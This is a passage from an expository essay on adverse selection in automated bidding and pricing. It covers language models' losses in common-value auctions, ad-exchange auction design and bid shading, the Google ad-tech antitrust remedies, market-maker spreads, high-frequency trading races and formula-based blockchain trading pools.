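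The losses grow with the number of bidders, as they do for people. Shah and colleagues compare the models' losses with average human losses of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's 1986 study. But Kagel's table of that study shows an average profit in every four-bidder session. Beginners are probably a better comparison for a model that bids once. In another experiment Kagel reports, with errors of up to $12, beginners lost an average of $1.32 in first-price auctions with four bidders and $3.75 with seven.

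Unlike people, GPT-4o did not improve with practice. When Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds with private values and showed it all the earlier results, its errors in the last five rounds were about as large as in the first five.

### How far to trust the results

The narrow range of values makes the common-value results hard to interpret. An estimate from $9 to $40 is compatible with every value from $20 to $29, so it gives the bidder no information about the item's value. More than three quarters of the estimates fall in this band. A bidder who sees an estimate of $38 should still expect the item to be worth $24.50. One who bids $30 has overlooked the stated range, which is a cruder mistake than the winner's curse. GPT-4o seems to have made this mistake. Winners of the seven-bidder auctions lost $5.55 on average, so if those auctions used the same range, the winners paid an average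 of about $30 for something worth at most $29.

The theoretical benchmark is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues' formula for first-price common-value auctions requires an estimate at least $20 above the lowest possible value and at least $20 below the highest. The values range from $20 to $29, so no estimate can meet both conditions. GPT-4o's losses don't depend on the formula, but Shah and colleagues don't report GPT-5-mini's profits, so some of that model's apparent error may come from the benchmark.

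The samples are also small, with about 30 usable bids per common-value format for every model except GPT-4o. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published averages, and the common-value figures come without a margin of error.

The newest of the five models, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), another study of language models in auctions, covers only private values. In *MarketBench* (2026), models bid for tasks without knowing whether they could complete them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6% of its simulated auctions by bidding aggressively, although it was poor at predicting its own success. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% and earned about $0.006 per task, but it would have earned $0.385 with perfect knowledge of its abilities. Both models misjudged their own abilities, which is a different problem from misreading what a win implies about rivals' estimates.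 There seems to be no published common-value test of a 2026 model, and no test of any language model on the "Acquiring a Company" problem.

### Calculating the correction

One remedy is to have the language model estimate the item's value and ordinary code calculate the bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) offers some support for this approach. In its tests, six small reasoning models received a list of possible bids and the estimated chance of winning with each, which was enough information for an exact calculator to find the best bid. The models sometimes chose a different bid even when their own written working ranked the best one first, and their wrong answers tended toward the highest bid on the list.

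The code needs the size of the estimating errors and the number of rivals as inputs. An agent that resells what it buys can learn much of this from its own records. The average gap between its estimates and the resale values of the items it won is the correction it needed to break even on them. But the figure may be wrong for an auction with more rivals, or with rivals who bid differently.

Suppose an agent in the three-bidder pallet auction subtracts $10 from its estimate while both rivals bid their full estimates. The agent wins only when its estimate is at least $10 higher than both of theirs. In those cases, its estimate is $12.50 too high on average, so it still loses an average of $2.50. The best fixed reduction against these rivals is $20. The agent then makes an average of $5 when it wins, but it wins only about one auction in 24. A firm that judged the agent by how often it won might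 be tempted to raise the agent's bids, as Zillow's managers did when purchases fell behind target.

### Information from the seller or the auction

Sellers often have information that would make bidders' estimates more accurate. Milgrom and Weber proved that a seller can raise the expected price by committing in advance to publish expert appraisals, whether or not they are favorable. This works because careful bidders lower their bids on the assumption that their own estimate is the highest, which is too pessimistic for everyone except the bidder whose estimate really is the highest. Honest information therefore tends to be good news for the others, who bid more, and the leading bidder has to bid more to stay ahead.

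In an ascending auction, bidders get similar information from the prices at which rivals drop out. In Milgrom and Weber's model, this format earns the seller more on average than a second-price auction, which earns at least as much as a first-price one.

These results assume that bidders correct for the winner's curse. If they don't, disclosure can lower the price by showing an overoptimistic leading bidder that its estimate is too high. Kagel and Levin tested this by announcing the lowest of the bidders' estimates. In groups of three or four, the seller's revenue rose, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it fell by $1.79, against a predicted rise of $1.78. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, objected that the benchmark used for the prediction was not an equilibrium, which casts doubt on the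 predicted rise but not on the measured fall.

Ascending auctions had a similar effect on beginners. With seven bidders and errors of up to $12, Kagel reports that the average loss fell from $3.75 in first-price auctions to $1.80 in ascending ones, and the seller received $1.95 less. Among very experienced bidders in groups of four, with errors of up to $18, the ascending auction raised the seller's revenue by $2.21. A seller therefore has the least reason to offer disclosure to the buyers who need it most. Eyster and Rabin make the same point about sellers who face cursed bidders.

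Disclosure can also lower the price when one bidder knows more than the rest. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction*, found that this seems to happen when the seller's information complements what the informed bidder already knows. For example, a seismic survey might be much more useful to a firm that has drilled next door. In the more usual case, where an item's value is partly private and partly common, Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, found that information from the auctioneer raises revenue and efficiency.

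Language models may find ascending auctions easier than sealed ones, but the evidence comes from bidders who knew their own values and didn't have to infer anything about the item from a rival's exit. In one such setting, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% in a sealed second-price auction and 0.8% in an ascending one. GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy at the start and never completed the step-by-step bidding, so it has no result.

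A seller can also protect cursed bidders by restricting when a sale goes through. In the wallet game, Chen and colleagues would sell only if the losing bidder's wallet contains at least $50, so that the winner's guess of $50 is never too high. Both wallets contain that much only a quarter of the time, so the seller would give up three sales in four.

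## Bidding programs that buy advertising space

While a web page loads, programs bid for each of its advertising spaces. Google says its system handles 55 million requests per second, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*. Advertisers can't inspect spaces at that speed, so they rely on a program's estimate of what each one is worth.

The value of an advertising space is partly common and partly private. A visit from an automated program, or bot, is worthless to every advertiser, while a visit from a runner who needs new shoes is worth far more to a shoe shop than to a bank. Some bidders can recognize these visitors and others can't, so the less-informed bidders tend to win the spaces that better-informed bidders didn't want.

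### From page view to bid

The publisher, which owns the website, uses a program called an ad server to choose the ad for each space. The ad server offers the space to one or more exchanges, which run the auctions. An exchange sends bidders a short description, typically the page's address, the size of the space, the type of device and the viewer's rough location, sometimes with an identifier that links the viewer to earlier visits. Most advertisers bid through a demand-side platform, a service whose software bids for many advertisers and has about a tenth of a second to reply. The winner's ad then appears. Each showing is called an impression, and the industry quotes prices per thousand impressions.

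Suppose a shoe shop makes $100 on each sale. Its program predicts that a viewer has a 0.2% chance of clicking on the ad and that 4% of those who click will buy. The impression is worth 0.8 cents to the shop, or $8 per thousand. But this is an average over all impressions with the same description. If half of them come from bots and are worth nothing, the rest are worth $16 per thousand.

The publisher knows how crowded the page is and whether it has been buying visitors from a dubious supplier. A rival shop may know that the viewer left a pair of shoes in its online basket yesterday. The exchange receives all the bids, and the company that runs it decides how much to reveal about its rules.

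### Advertisers who cannot measure results

*Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising* (Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom, 2016) analyzes what happens when only some advertisers can tell good impressions from bad. "Performance" advertisers want an immediate click or purchase, so they can learn from past results which impressions work. "Brand" advertisers want people to remember a product or hear about a film opening, and they can't easily trace the effect of a single ad.

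In the model, an impression is worth C × M to an advertiser. C is the viewer's general quality, such as income and responsiveness to ads, and is the same for all advertisers. M measures how well the viewer matches that particular advertiser. Each performance advertiser knows its own C × M, but not C or M separately. The brand advertiser knows only what impressions are worth to it on average.

For example, suppose C is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the brand advertiser's M is always 2. A thousand impressions are then worth $2 or $6 to it, or $4 on average. Two performance advertisers also bid. The weaker match always has an M of 1, while the better match has an M equally likely to be 1.5 or 3. The four cases below are equally likely.

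| Viewer | Best match | Top performance bid | Second performance bid | Value to brand advertiser | Winner if brand bids $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Ordinary | $1.50 | $1 | $2 | Brand |
| C = 1 | Strong | $3.00 | $1 | $2 | Brand |
| C = 3 | Ordinary | $4.50 | $3 | $6 | Performance |
| C = 3 | Strong | $9.00 | $3 | $6 | Performance |

In a second-price auction, a brand advertiser that bids its average value of $4 wins every low-quality viewer and no high-quality ones. It pays $2.25 on average for impressions worth $2. It would do better to raise its bid to $5 than to lower it, because it would then also win the third case, whose profit would outweigh the loss on the second. The impressions it won would still be worth less than average.

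A contract with the publisher may not solve the problem. Publishers often promise a brand advertiser a number of impressions, but first offer each impression on an exchange at a minimum price and give the advertiser only those that don't sell. Arnosti and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as bidding the minimum price on the advertiser's behalf.

### The modified second-bid auction

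Their remedy is to allocate the impression based on the ratio of the top two performance bids, not their size. The top performance bidder wins only if its bid is more than α times the second-highest, where the publisher sets α ≥ 1 in advance. If it wins, it pays α times the second-highest bid. Otherwise, the impression goes to the brand advertiser.

With α = 2, the performance bidder wins both strong matches in the table, because $3 is three times $1 and $9 is three times $3. The brand advertiser gets both ordinary matches, which are worth $4 on average, the same as all impressions. A better viewer raises both bids in proportion, so C cancels out of the ratio and doesn't affect who wins. In this example, every impression goes to the advertiser that values it most.

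The publisher could in theory use all the bids to estimate C and then award the impression to whichever advertiser probably values it most. But a performance advertiser could open a second account and submit a tiny bid, which would make the viewer look worthless and rule out the brand advertiser. In the modified auction, a small extra bid has no effect, and a larger one can only raise the price its owner pays. Arnosti and colleagues prove that this is the only auction without random choices that treats performance bidders alike, gives them no reason to misstate their values or use false names, and protects the brand advertiser from adverse selection.

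If match values follow a power law, in which a few viewers are worth far more than the rest, the modified auction with a suitable α secures at least 94.8% of the total value that a publisher who could see C would achieve. An ordinary second-price auction may secure only about half, even with the best minimum price. A power law is plausible when much of an advertiser's gain comes from people who have just looked at its products. With no restriction on match values, the modified auction also guarantees only half of that value.

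The protection can misallocate an impression when two performance advertisers are both an excellent match for the viewer. If two shops sell the shoes that a viewer wants, their bids will be close together, and the brand advertiser will win the impression even if either shop values it more. The method also assumes that a viewer's general quality is unrelated to how well the viewer matches each advertiser. If rich viewers are an especially good match for one performance bidder, the ratio of the bids will depend partly on quality, and some adverse selection will return. Milgrom and Beck invented the design and were paid advisers to OpenX, an advertising company that applied for a patent on it. Their results are mathematical proofs, not measurements from a working exchange.

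### First-price auctions and bid shading

In a second-price auction, an advertiser that knows what an impression is worth can simply bid that amount. Exchanges then moved to first-price auctions, and *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) describes the change as extremely rapid. An advertiser that kept bidding its full value would make no profit on the impressions it won, so demand-side platforms wrote software to shade bids, which means lowering them below that value.

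A shading program chooses the bid b that maximizes (v − b)F(b), where v is the impression's value and F(b) is the chance that b wins. Suppose v is $8, as it is for the shoe shop, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. F(b) is then b/10, and the expected profit is (8 − b)b/10, which is greatest at b = 4. The shop wins 40% of the auctions and makes $4 per thousand on the impressions it wins, which averages $1.60 per thousand over all the impressions it bids on.

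This calculation assumes that the impressions the shop wins are worth as much as those it loses. But if rivals can recognize bots, a low rival bid suggests that the impression was shown to a bot. Suppose the impression is worth 8 + k(r − 5) to the shop, where r is the highest rival bid and k is how much the value rises with each extra dollar of r. The average value over all impressions is still $8. But a bid of b wins only when r is below b, and r then averages b/2, so the expected profit becomes (8 − 5k + kb/2 − b)b/10. For k below 1.6, the best bid is (8 − 5k)/(2 − k).

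| k | Average value of impressions won at $4 | Expected profit from bidding $4 | Best bid | Expected profit from best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $6.50 | $1.00 | $3.67 | $1.01 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $0.40 | $3.00 | $0.45 |
| 1.5 | $3.50 | −$0.20 | $1.00 | $0.03 |

The shop can't fix this just by updating v from the results of the impressions it wins. With k = 1, it would find that those impressions are worth $5 and reduce its bid to $2.50. The next batch would be worth only $4.25, so it would reduce its bid again, eventually settling at $2. That is below the best bid of $3, because the standard formula ignores the better impressions that a higher bid would win. To find the best bid, the shop has to measure how value changes with the bid, for example by bidding different amounts at random for similar impressions.

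Shading saves advertisers a lot of money. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) reports that prices would have roughly doubled without it. The system tested in the paper produced about 7% more surplus than simpler methods that bid the probable winning price, and the paper values the gains from shading at $18 million to $100 million. It also cites estimates that the move to first-price auctions had raised average prices by 5% to 50%, and a report from one selling platform that 10% of advertisers stopped bidding after it switched.

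These savings are a poor measure of adverse selection. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) defines surplus as the difference between the original bid and the shaded bid when the advertiser wins. By that definition, a program that values bot visits at $8 per thousand and pays $4 has gained $4 per thousand.

How well a program can estimate F depends on what the exchange reports. Some exchanges tell every bidder the minimum price that would have won, while others report only whether the bidder won or lost. Google, Rubicon and AppNexus also offered to shade bids for advertisers without their own software. An exchange has the best data for shading bids, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when advertisers pay more.

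### Google as bidder and auctioneer

Google owns tools on every side of this market. AdWords and DV360 buy impressions for advertisers, AdX is an exchange, and DoubleClick for Publishers, or DFP, is an ad server. In April 2025, in *United States v. Google*, a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) describes three Google policies that the court criticized:

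- First Look let bids on AdX win before DFP had even considered bids from other exchanges, which were sometimes higher.
- Last Look let AdX adjust its bid after seeing the highest bid from a rival exchange, in an auction that was sealed for everyone else.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers that used DFP from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

First Look and Last Look could both leave bidders on other exchanges with the impressions that AdX's bidders had turned down. If AdX can respond last and one of its bidders knows exactly what an impression is worth, that bidder will beat a $4 bid from another exchange whenever the impression is worth more. The bidder on the other exchange then wins only impressions worth $4 or less, much as in the "Acquiring a Company" problem.

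Real bidders on AdX had less precise information than this, and the court was deciding an antitrust case, so it did not measure adverse selection. AdX could use Last Look to win by the smallest possible margin even when it had no better information about the viewer. Unified Pricing Rules mainly hurt publishers, who could no longer set a higher minimum price for AdX to offset its advantages.

On September 2, 2026, the court ordered changes to Google's ad system but declined to break it up (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) says AdX must submit real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to stop discriminatory bidding by AdWords. Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's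 Ad Tech* (2026) says AdWords may not steer bids toward Google's own exchange and ad server unless this serves the return the advertiser has asked for. The rule matters because an advertiser using AdWords relies on a bidding program whose owner also profits from the exchange.

The order has gaps. It will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted, and Montoya notes that DV360, which large advertisers use, is exempt from the data-sharing and interoperability requirements. The court also refused to make DFP's final auction logic open source, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026). Advertisers will have to rely on Google's account of its rules, and on a court-appointed monitor and technical committee to check that Google complies. The judge gave both sides 30 days to propose a final judgment. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad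 Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the government might still challenge the refusal to break up the company.

Google had argued that a breakup was unnecessary. In a May 2025 filing, it offered to drop Unified Pricing Rules, not rebuild First Look or Last Look, and accept a trustee for three years (Google, 2025). In its brief after the remedies trial, Google added that the government's lead economist had accepted that divestiture would be unnecessary if rules on Google's conduct were well designed and enforced. Montoya is less confident, because Google had repeatedly found new ways to favor itself after dropping a policy that customers disliked.

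### Sites built to attract bidding programs

Publishers can also exploit bidding programs. "Made for advertising" sites publish cheap content mainly to carry ads. If a program favors low prices and ads that stay on screen, a publisher can design pages that score well on both but offer little to hold a reader's attention. The publisher then profits from knowing both how the program chooses ad space and what the page is like.

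In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers studied $123 million of spending by 21 American marketers. It found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a demand-side platform effectively reached consumers. Fees took 29 cents, and the other 35 cents went on bots, ads nobody could see, ads the marketers couldn't measure, and made-for-advertising sites.

The share of spending that goes to made-for-advertising sites has since fallen. ANA (2025) put the median at 0.8%, down from 15% two years earlier. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports a rise to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, from between 0.4% and 0.6% during 2025. It also warns of new variants such as sites filled with "AI slop". The 2026 figures come from 66 marketers who spent $160 million that quarter. Marketers who join such a project may well be more careful than most, so the share across the whole market could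 be higher.

Other kinds of waste are now much larger. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a record 45.1% of spending reached impressions that met all the benchmark's quality standards. Only 0.1% went to detected bots and other invalid traffic. But the less efficient half of advertisers spent 22.7% of their money on impressions whose quality they couldn't measure, compared with 10.4% for the other half.

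The less efficient half paid $6.55 per thousand impressions, while the other half paid $7.90. After Fiducia excluded impressions that failed the quality standards, the less efficient half's cost was higher, at $13.80 against $11.94. A low price can therefore be a warning, but it isn't a reliable one. In the first quarter, the less efficient half paid more even before the adjustment, at $7.40 against $5.45.

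Advertisers can avoid some bad sites by restricting where their programs bid. Reed Smith's *Ad Bites 7 ANA Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* notes that open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, typically had more made-for-advertising impressions than private ones, which admit selected buyers. But when the ANA split its early 2026 sample in half by how much of each advertiser's spending reached good impressions, both halves had spent just over 60% of their money in private marketplaces. They differed more clearly in how many sites and apps they used, with about 33,000 for the more efficient half and about 67,000 for the other. The ANA therefore recommends a shorter list of sites and apps. Because it grouped advertisers by their results, though, the comparison can't establish that a shorter list caused the better ones.

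### When more information makes selection worse

One possible remedy is to tell bidders more about each impression. This helps an advertiser avoid bots and worthless pages, but it also helps the best-informed advertisers pick out the most valuable viewers and leave the rest.

Arnosti and colleagues describe an advertiser that offers $1 per click to reach university students. It values a click at $1.50 from a science or engineering student and $0.50 from any other student. If half of students study those subjects, its offer matches the average value. A second advertiser then offers $1.25 per click for science and engineering students only. It wins all of those students, so the first advertiser pays $1 for clicks worth $0.50.

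Part of the loss is value that neither advertiser gets, because the science and engineering students go to the advertiser that values them less. If a click is worth exactly $1.25 to the second advertiser, the average value per click falls from $1 to about $0.88. The first advertiser could prevent this by bidding separately for the two groups, but it would need to know what each group is worth and do the same for every other division that a rival might use.

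The website could instead hide students' subjects from both advertisers. If other students are worth nothing to the second advertiser, it would offer at most $0.63 for a click from an unidentified student, and the first advertiser would win every such click. The economists Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom call this kind of pooling conflation and have defended it as a way to limit selective buying and keep enough bidders competing for each item.

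Pooling can also prevent good matches. In the earlier table, if the publisher hid everything about the viewer, the brand advertiser would be the highest bidder for every impression, at an average value of $4. The ordinary second-price auction achieves a higher average of $4.38 when the brand advertiser bids $4, despite the adverse selection, because the performance advertisers can still find the viewers who suit them best. A publisher can reduce this loss by hiding only the details that indicate a viewer's general quality and revealing those that indicate a good match, but some details, such as a recent search for an expensive watch, indicate both.

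## Programs that post prices in financial markets

A market maker is a person or program that posts prices at which it will both buy and sell. Unlike an advertising bidder, which sees a description of each impression before it bids, a market maker has to set its prices first and then trade with whoever accepts them. Programs now set many of these prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) cites studies in which algorithms set the price for about 42% of stock trades and 60% of currency trades.

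Market makers earn the spread, which is the gap between their selling price and their lower buying price. A program that sells at 101 and buys at 99 makes 2 each time it does both. It loses to informed traders, who know something about the asset's value that the current price doesn't reflect. These traders buy only when the program's price is too low and sell only when it is too high.

### The break-even spread

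In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how wide the spread has to be. Suppose an asset is worth 110 or 90 with equal chance, 20% of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. When the asset is worth 110, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so 60% of orders are to buy. When it is worth 90, only 40% are. A buy order therefore raises the chance that the asset is worth 110 from 50% to 60%, which makes its average value 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102. By the same reasoning, its average value after a sell order is 98.

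These are the break-even prices. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, write the general rule as two equations:

- selling price = E[value | a trader buys at that price]
- buying price = E[value | a trader sells at that price]

This is the rule from the "Acquiring a Company" problem, applied in both directions.

A program that traded at 100, the asset's average value, would lose 10 to each informed trader and break even with everyone else, for an average loss of 2 per trade. If it sells at 102 and buys at 98 instead, it loses 8 to each informed trader and gains 2 from each of the others. Over 100 trades, it loses 160 to the 20 informed traders and gains 160 from the other 80. The uninformed traders therefore pay for the informed traders' profits, and the program needs the spread to break even, even if it has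 no running costs.

Some uninformed traders may refuse to pay that much. If half of them leave, informed traders make up a third of those who remain, and the break-even prices move to 103.33 and 96.67. If the rest of the uninformed traders won't pay more than 3 to trade, they leave too. The market then unravels like Akerlof's used-car market, because the only safe prices are 110 and 90, at which the informed traders have nothing to gain.

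A program can also learn from the orders it receives. After one buy order, it breaks even by selling at about 103.85 or buying at 100, and further buy orders push both prices higher. If the asset is worth 110, the program will typically receive about 20 more buy orders than sell orders in the first 100 trades. By then, it will estimate the probability that the asset is worth 110 at more than 99.9%. If the value then drops to 90, the program will still pay informed sellers almost 110, and its price will take roughly another 100 trades to fall back to 100.

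Brahma and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in earlier market-making programs. They built a learning program that widens its range of possible values when recent orders look unlikely under its current estimate. In simulations and in experiments with human traders, it had a lower expected loss than a standard formula-based market maker that offered similar spreads. Unlike the formula-based market maker, however, it had no cap on its worst possible loss.

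Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, adds the informed trader's choice of how much to trade. Market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't separate the informed trader's order from those of people trading for other reasons. The informed trader limits the size of the order to avoid moving the price too far. When there is more uninformed trading, each order moves the price less, so the informed trader places a larger one. In the one-round version, trading halves the variance in the market makers' estimate of the asset's value, however much uninformed trading there is.

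### Measuring who is informed

In real markets, the share of traders who are informed is unknown, but programs can estimate it from markouts, which compare the price of each trade with the market price a short time later. If a program buys at 98 and the market price is 97 thirty seconds later, the markout is −1. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 30-second markouts to compare simple quoting rules in simulated markets. In most of these markets, large orders at the best available price had worse markouts than small ones, because more of the order was filled when the price moved against it. Orders at the second-best price didn't have this problem.

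Some dealers also quote different prices to different clients. In *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading*, Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025) model a dealer that sorts its clients into tiers by how far prices tend to move against it after it trades with them. They point out that a wide spread gives incomplete protection, because although fewer clients accept a poor price, one who does may have private information or may have noticed that the dealer's price is out of date.

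A dealer's prices can also reveal its position. If it has bought too many euros, it will lower its prices to attract buyers. A client who notices can sell euros and push the price down before the dealer has sold its surplus. Barzykin and colleagues call this price reading. The client exploits knowledge of the dealer's program, as traders did with a robot run by the firm Timber Hill, and doesn't need to know anything about the euro.

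### Races to take a stale price

Even public news can cause adverse selection if some traders react to it faster than others. Suppose a program offers to sell a share at 100.01, and news raises its value to 100.05. The program sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at 100.01. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the program is one of ten equally fast firms, its message has a one in ten chance of arriving first. Otherwise, it sells the share for 0.04 less than it is worth. An iBuyer such as Zillow can also have an outdated price, but homeowners respond much more slowly than trading firms.

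Ordinary market data don't include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used London Stock Exchange messages that include these failures. The data contained 2.2 billion messages and covered the FTSE 350 index of large and medium-sized companies over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

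Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute, or about 500 per trading day, for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies. Races most commonly lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or $50 on every $1 million traded. They attribute to races roughly a third of the effective spread, which is what traders actually pay to trade immediately. They also estimate that a market design without races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year. The data are now more than ten years old.

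### Batch auctions and delays

In 2015, Eric Budish and two coauthors had proposed a remedy in which an exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them all at a single price. When news arrived, a market maker would usually have time to cancel its orders before the interval ended. If it didn't, the firms trying to buy at its old price would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to the new value. Speed would still matter for news that arrived just before the interval ended. But if the fastest firms were a ten-thousandth of a second ahead of the market maker, only about one news item in 1,000 would arrive late enough for their lead to help them.

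*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this idea. At least two other teams reached the same conclusion as Budish. One of these teams, Wah and Wellman, also found that collecting orders brings efficiency gains beyond those from ending the races. But exchanges make money by selling faster access, so they have a reason to resist.

The best interval is also uncertain. One study in the review, by Fricke and Gerig, found that a typical large American stock would trade best with an auction every few seconds. Longer intervals make everyone wait longer to trade. Auctions also don't stop traders from profiting from private information. In the worked example, someone who knows that the asset is worth 110 can still buy it for 102 at the end of the interval.

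Another option is to delay incoming orders but let market makers cancel immediately. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one, so part of the problem moves there. In a model by Menkveld and Zoican, speeding up the whole exchange helps market makers update their prices, but they trade less with ordinary investors and more with fast rivals. The higher speed widens the spread only when news is frequent relative to ordinary orders.

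### Programs that learn what to charge

The break-even formulas require information about how many traders are informed and what the asset might be worth. Colliard and colleagues tested programs that start without this information and learn by trial and error. In each round, a client who wants to buy one share asks two programs for a price. The client buys if the lower price is below the share's value plus a private amount that reflects how much the client needs the share. Clients are therefore more likely to buy when the share is worth more, which exposes the programs to adverse selection.

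The programs use Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate of the average profit from every price on a list. It usually quotes the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it quoted. Colliard and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each version of the market. Each simulation had a million clients.

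The programs learned to protect themselves by charging more when clients were better informed, and they made a profit on average. But they charged more than Glosten and Milgrom's break-even price. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says the prices were sometimes almost twice the break-even level.

The example of the asset worth 110 or 90 shows why the programs stop cutting prices. If two programs both sell at 106, they make an average of 4 on each sale and share the buyers, so each makes 2 per buyer. A program that cuts its price to 105 wins every buyer and makes an average of 3. But the asset turns out to be worth 110 in 60% of these sales, and the program then loses 5, so a few unlucky sales can make 105 look like a bad price. If both sell at 104.50, cutting the price by a dollar raises the average profit per buyer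 by only 0.25, but the results of individual sales vary just as much. The programs also experiment less over time, so they settle on a price before they discover that a lower one would earn more.

Colliard and colleagues designed the simulations so that the programs could not collude. The programs still charge more than the break-even price because the profit from a given price varies, which makes it hard to learn whether a price cut is worthwhile. As adverse selection increases, the programs raise their prices, but the markup over the break-even price gets smaller. Colliard and colleagues point out that this contradicts the standard theory of competition. It happens in the simulations because profits at a given price vary more when there is no adverse selection, so the programs have more trouble learning whether to cut prices.

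The programs also respond unevenly to changes in the market. When Colliard and colleagues made the asset's value more variable after training, adverse selection increased, and the programs soon raised their prices because their profits had fallen. When the value became less variable, the programs kept charging the same prices because those prices now earned them more.

Adding more programs brought prices closer to the break-even level. Reducing the tick size, which regulators sometimes do to encourage competition, could make prices worse because the programs had more prices to test. According to HEC Paris, the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, and clients bear the cost of this slow learning. Colliard and colleagues found that if one program experimented for longer, its rival would eventually learn to cut prices too, so neither program's owner has much reason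 to fix the problem.

*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) proves that a different family of learning programs ends up, on average, close to competitive prices when the tick is small enough. In its model, every trader is informed and has to trade, buying if the asset is worth more than the midpoint of the two prices and selling if it is worth less. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 110, the break-even prices are 105 and 95. Doubling the range of values doubles the spread, even though the programs still make no profit, so regulators can't treat a wide spread as proof of collusion.

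### When informed trading is rare

Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, found that informed trading can do the most damage when there is little of it. They trained four types of market-making program and let them compete in a simulated market. Two types quoted aggressively and two conservatively, and one type in each pair received a rough estimate of the asset's true value. The other traders' orders came in bursts, with each order making more orders likely. The share of these traders who were informed varied, and the informed ones tended to buy when the asset was underpriced and sell when overpriced.

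The table shows the combined average final wealth of the four types, in the simulation's own units.

| Informed share of traders | Value changes little | Value changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.18 | −7.95 |
| 5% | 4.49 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 9.92 | 6.76 |
| 50% | 12.66 | 4.93 |
| 90% | 14.92 | 3.99 |
| 100% | 12.46 | 12.82 |

When few traders were informed, bursts of orders could push the price far from the asset's value. The programs built up large holdings at these prices and lost money when informed traders' orders eventually pushed the price back. When many traders were informed, the price was rarely more than a tick or two from the asset's value, so the programs had much less to lose. They didn't charge noticeably more when more traders were informed, which suggests that they benefited from more accurate prices.

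This seems to contradict Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which more informed traders mean a wider spread. But informed traders in that model never trade at a loss, while those in the simulation trade even when the price is correct. They then buy and sell equally often, and the programs earn the spread from them. The results are noisy, especially when the asset's value changes a lot, so they support the finding about rare informed trading better than they support a steady rise in profits.

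### Trading pools that quote by formula

Some market makers on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, can't react to news because they set prices by a fixed formula. These market makers are pools of money, and anyone can deposit money in one and receive a share of the fees that traders pay. The best-known type is the constant-product pool, which holds two assets and accepts any trade that keeps the product of their amounts the same.

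Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $200,000 in USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The product of the two amounts is 20 million, and the pool's price is $200,000 / 100 = $2,000 per ether. Then the price on large exchanges rises to $2,205, while the pool's price is still $2,000. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, buys ether from the pool until its price also reaches $2,205, which leaves the pool with about 95.24 ether and $210,000. The arbitrageur has paid $10,000 for 4.76 ether, or $2,100 each, and can sell the ether elsewhere for $10,500, a $500 gain that the depositors have missed out on.

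Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) named this kind of loss "loss-versus-rebalancing" in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*. It is the amount by which the pool falls behind a portfolio that makes the same trades at the market price, and it equals the arbitrageurs' profit before fees.

The size of the loss follows from the pool's formula. If the market price rises by a small fraction r:

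1. The pool sells a fraction r/2 of its ether. Ether makes up half of the pool's total value V, so the pool sells rV/4 worth.
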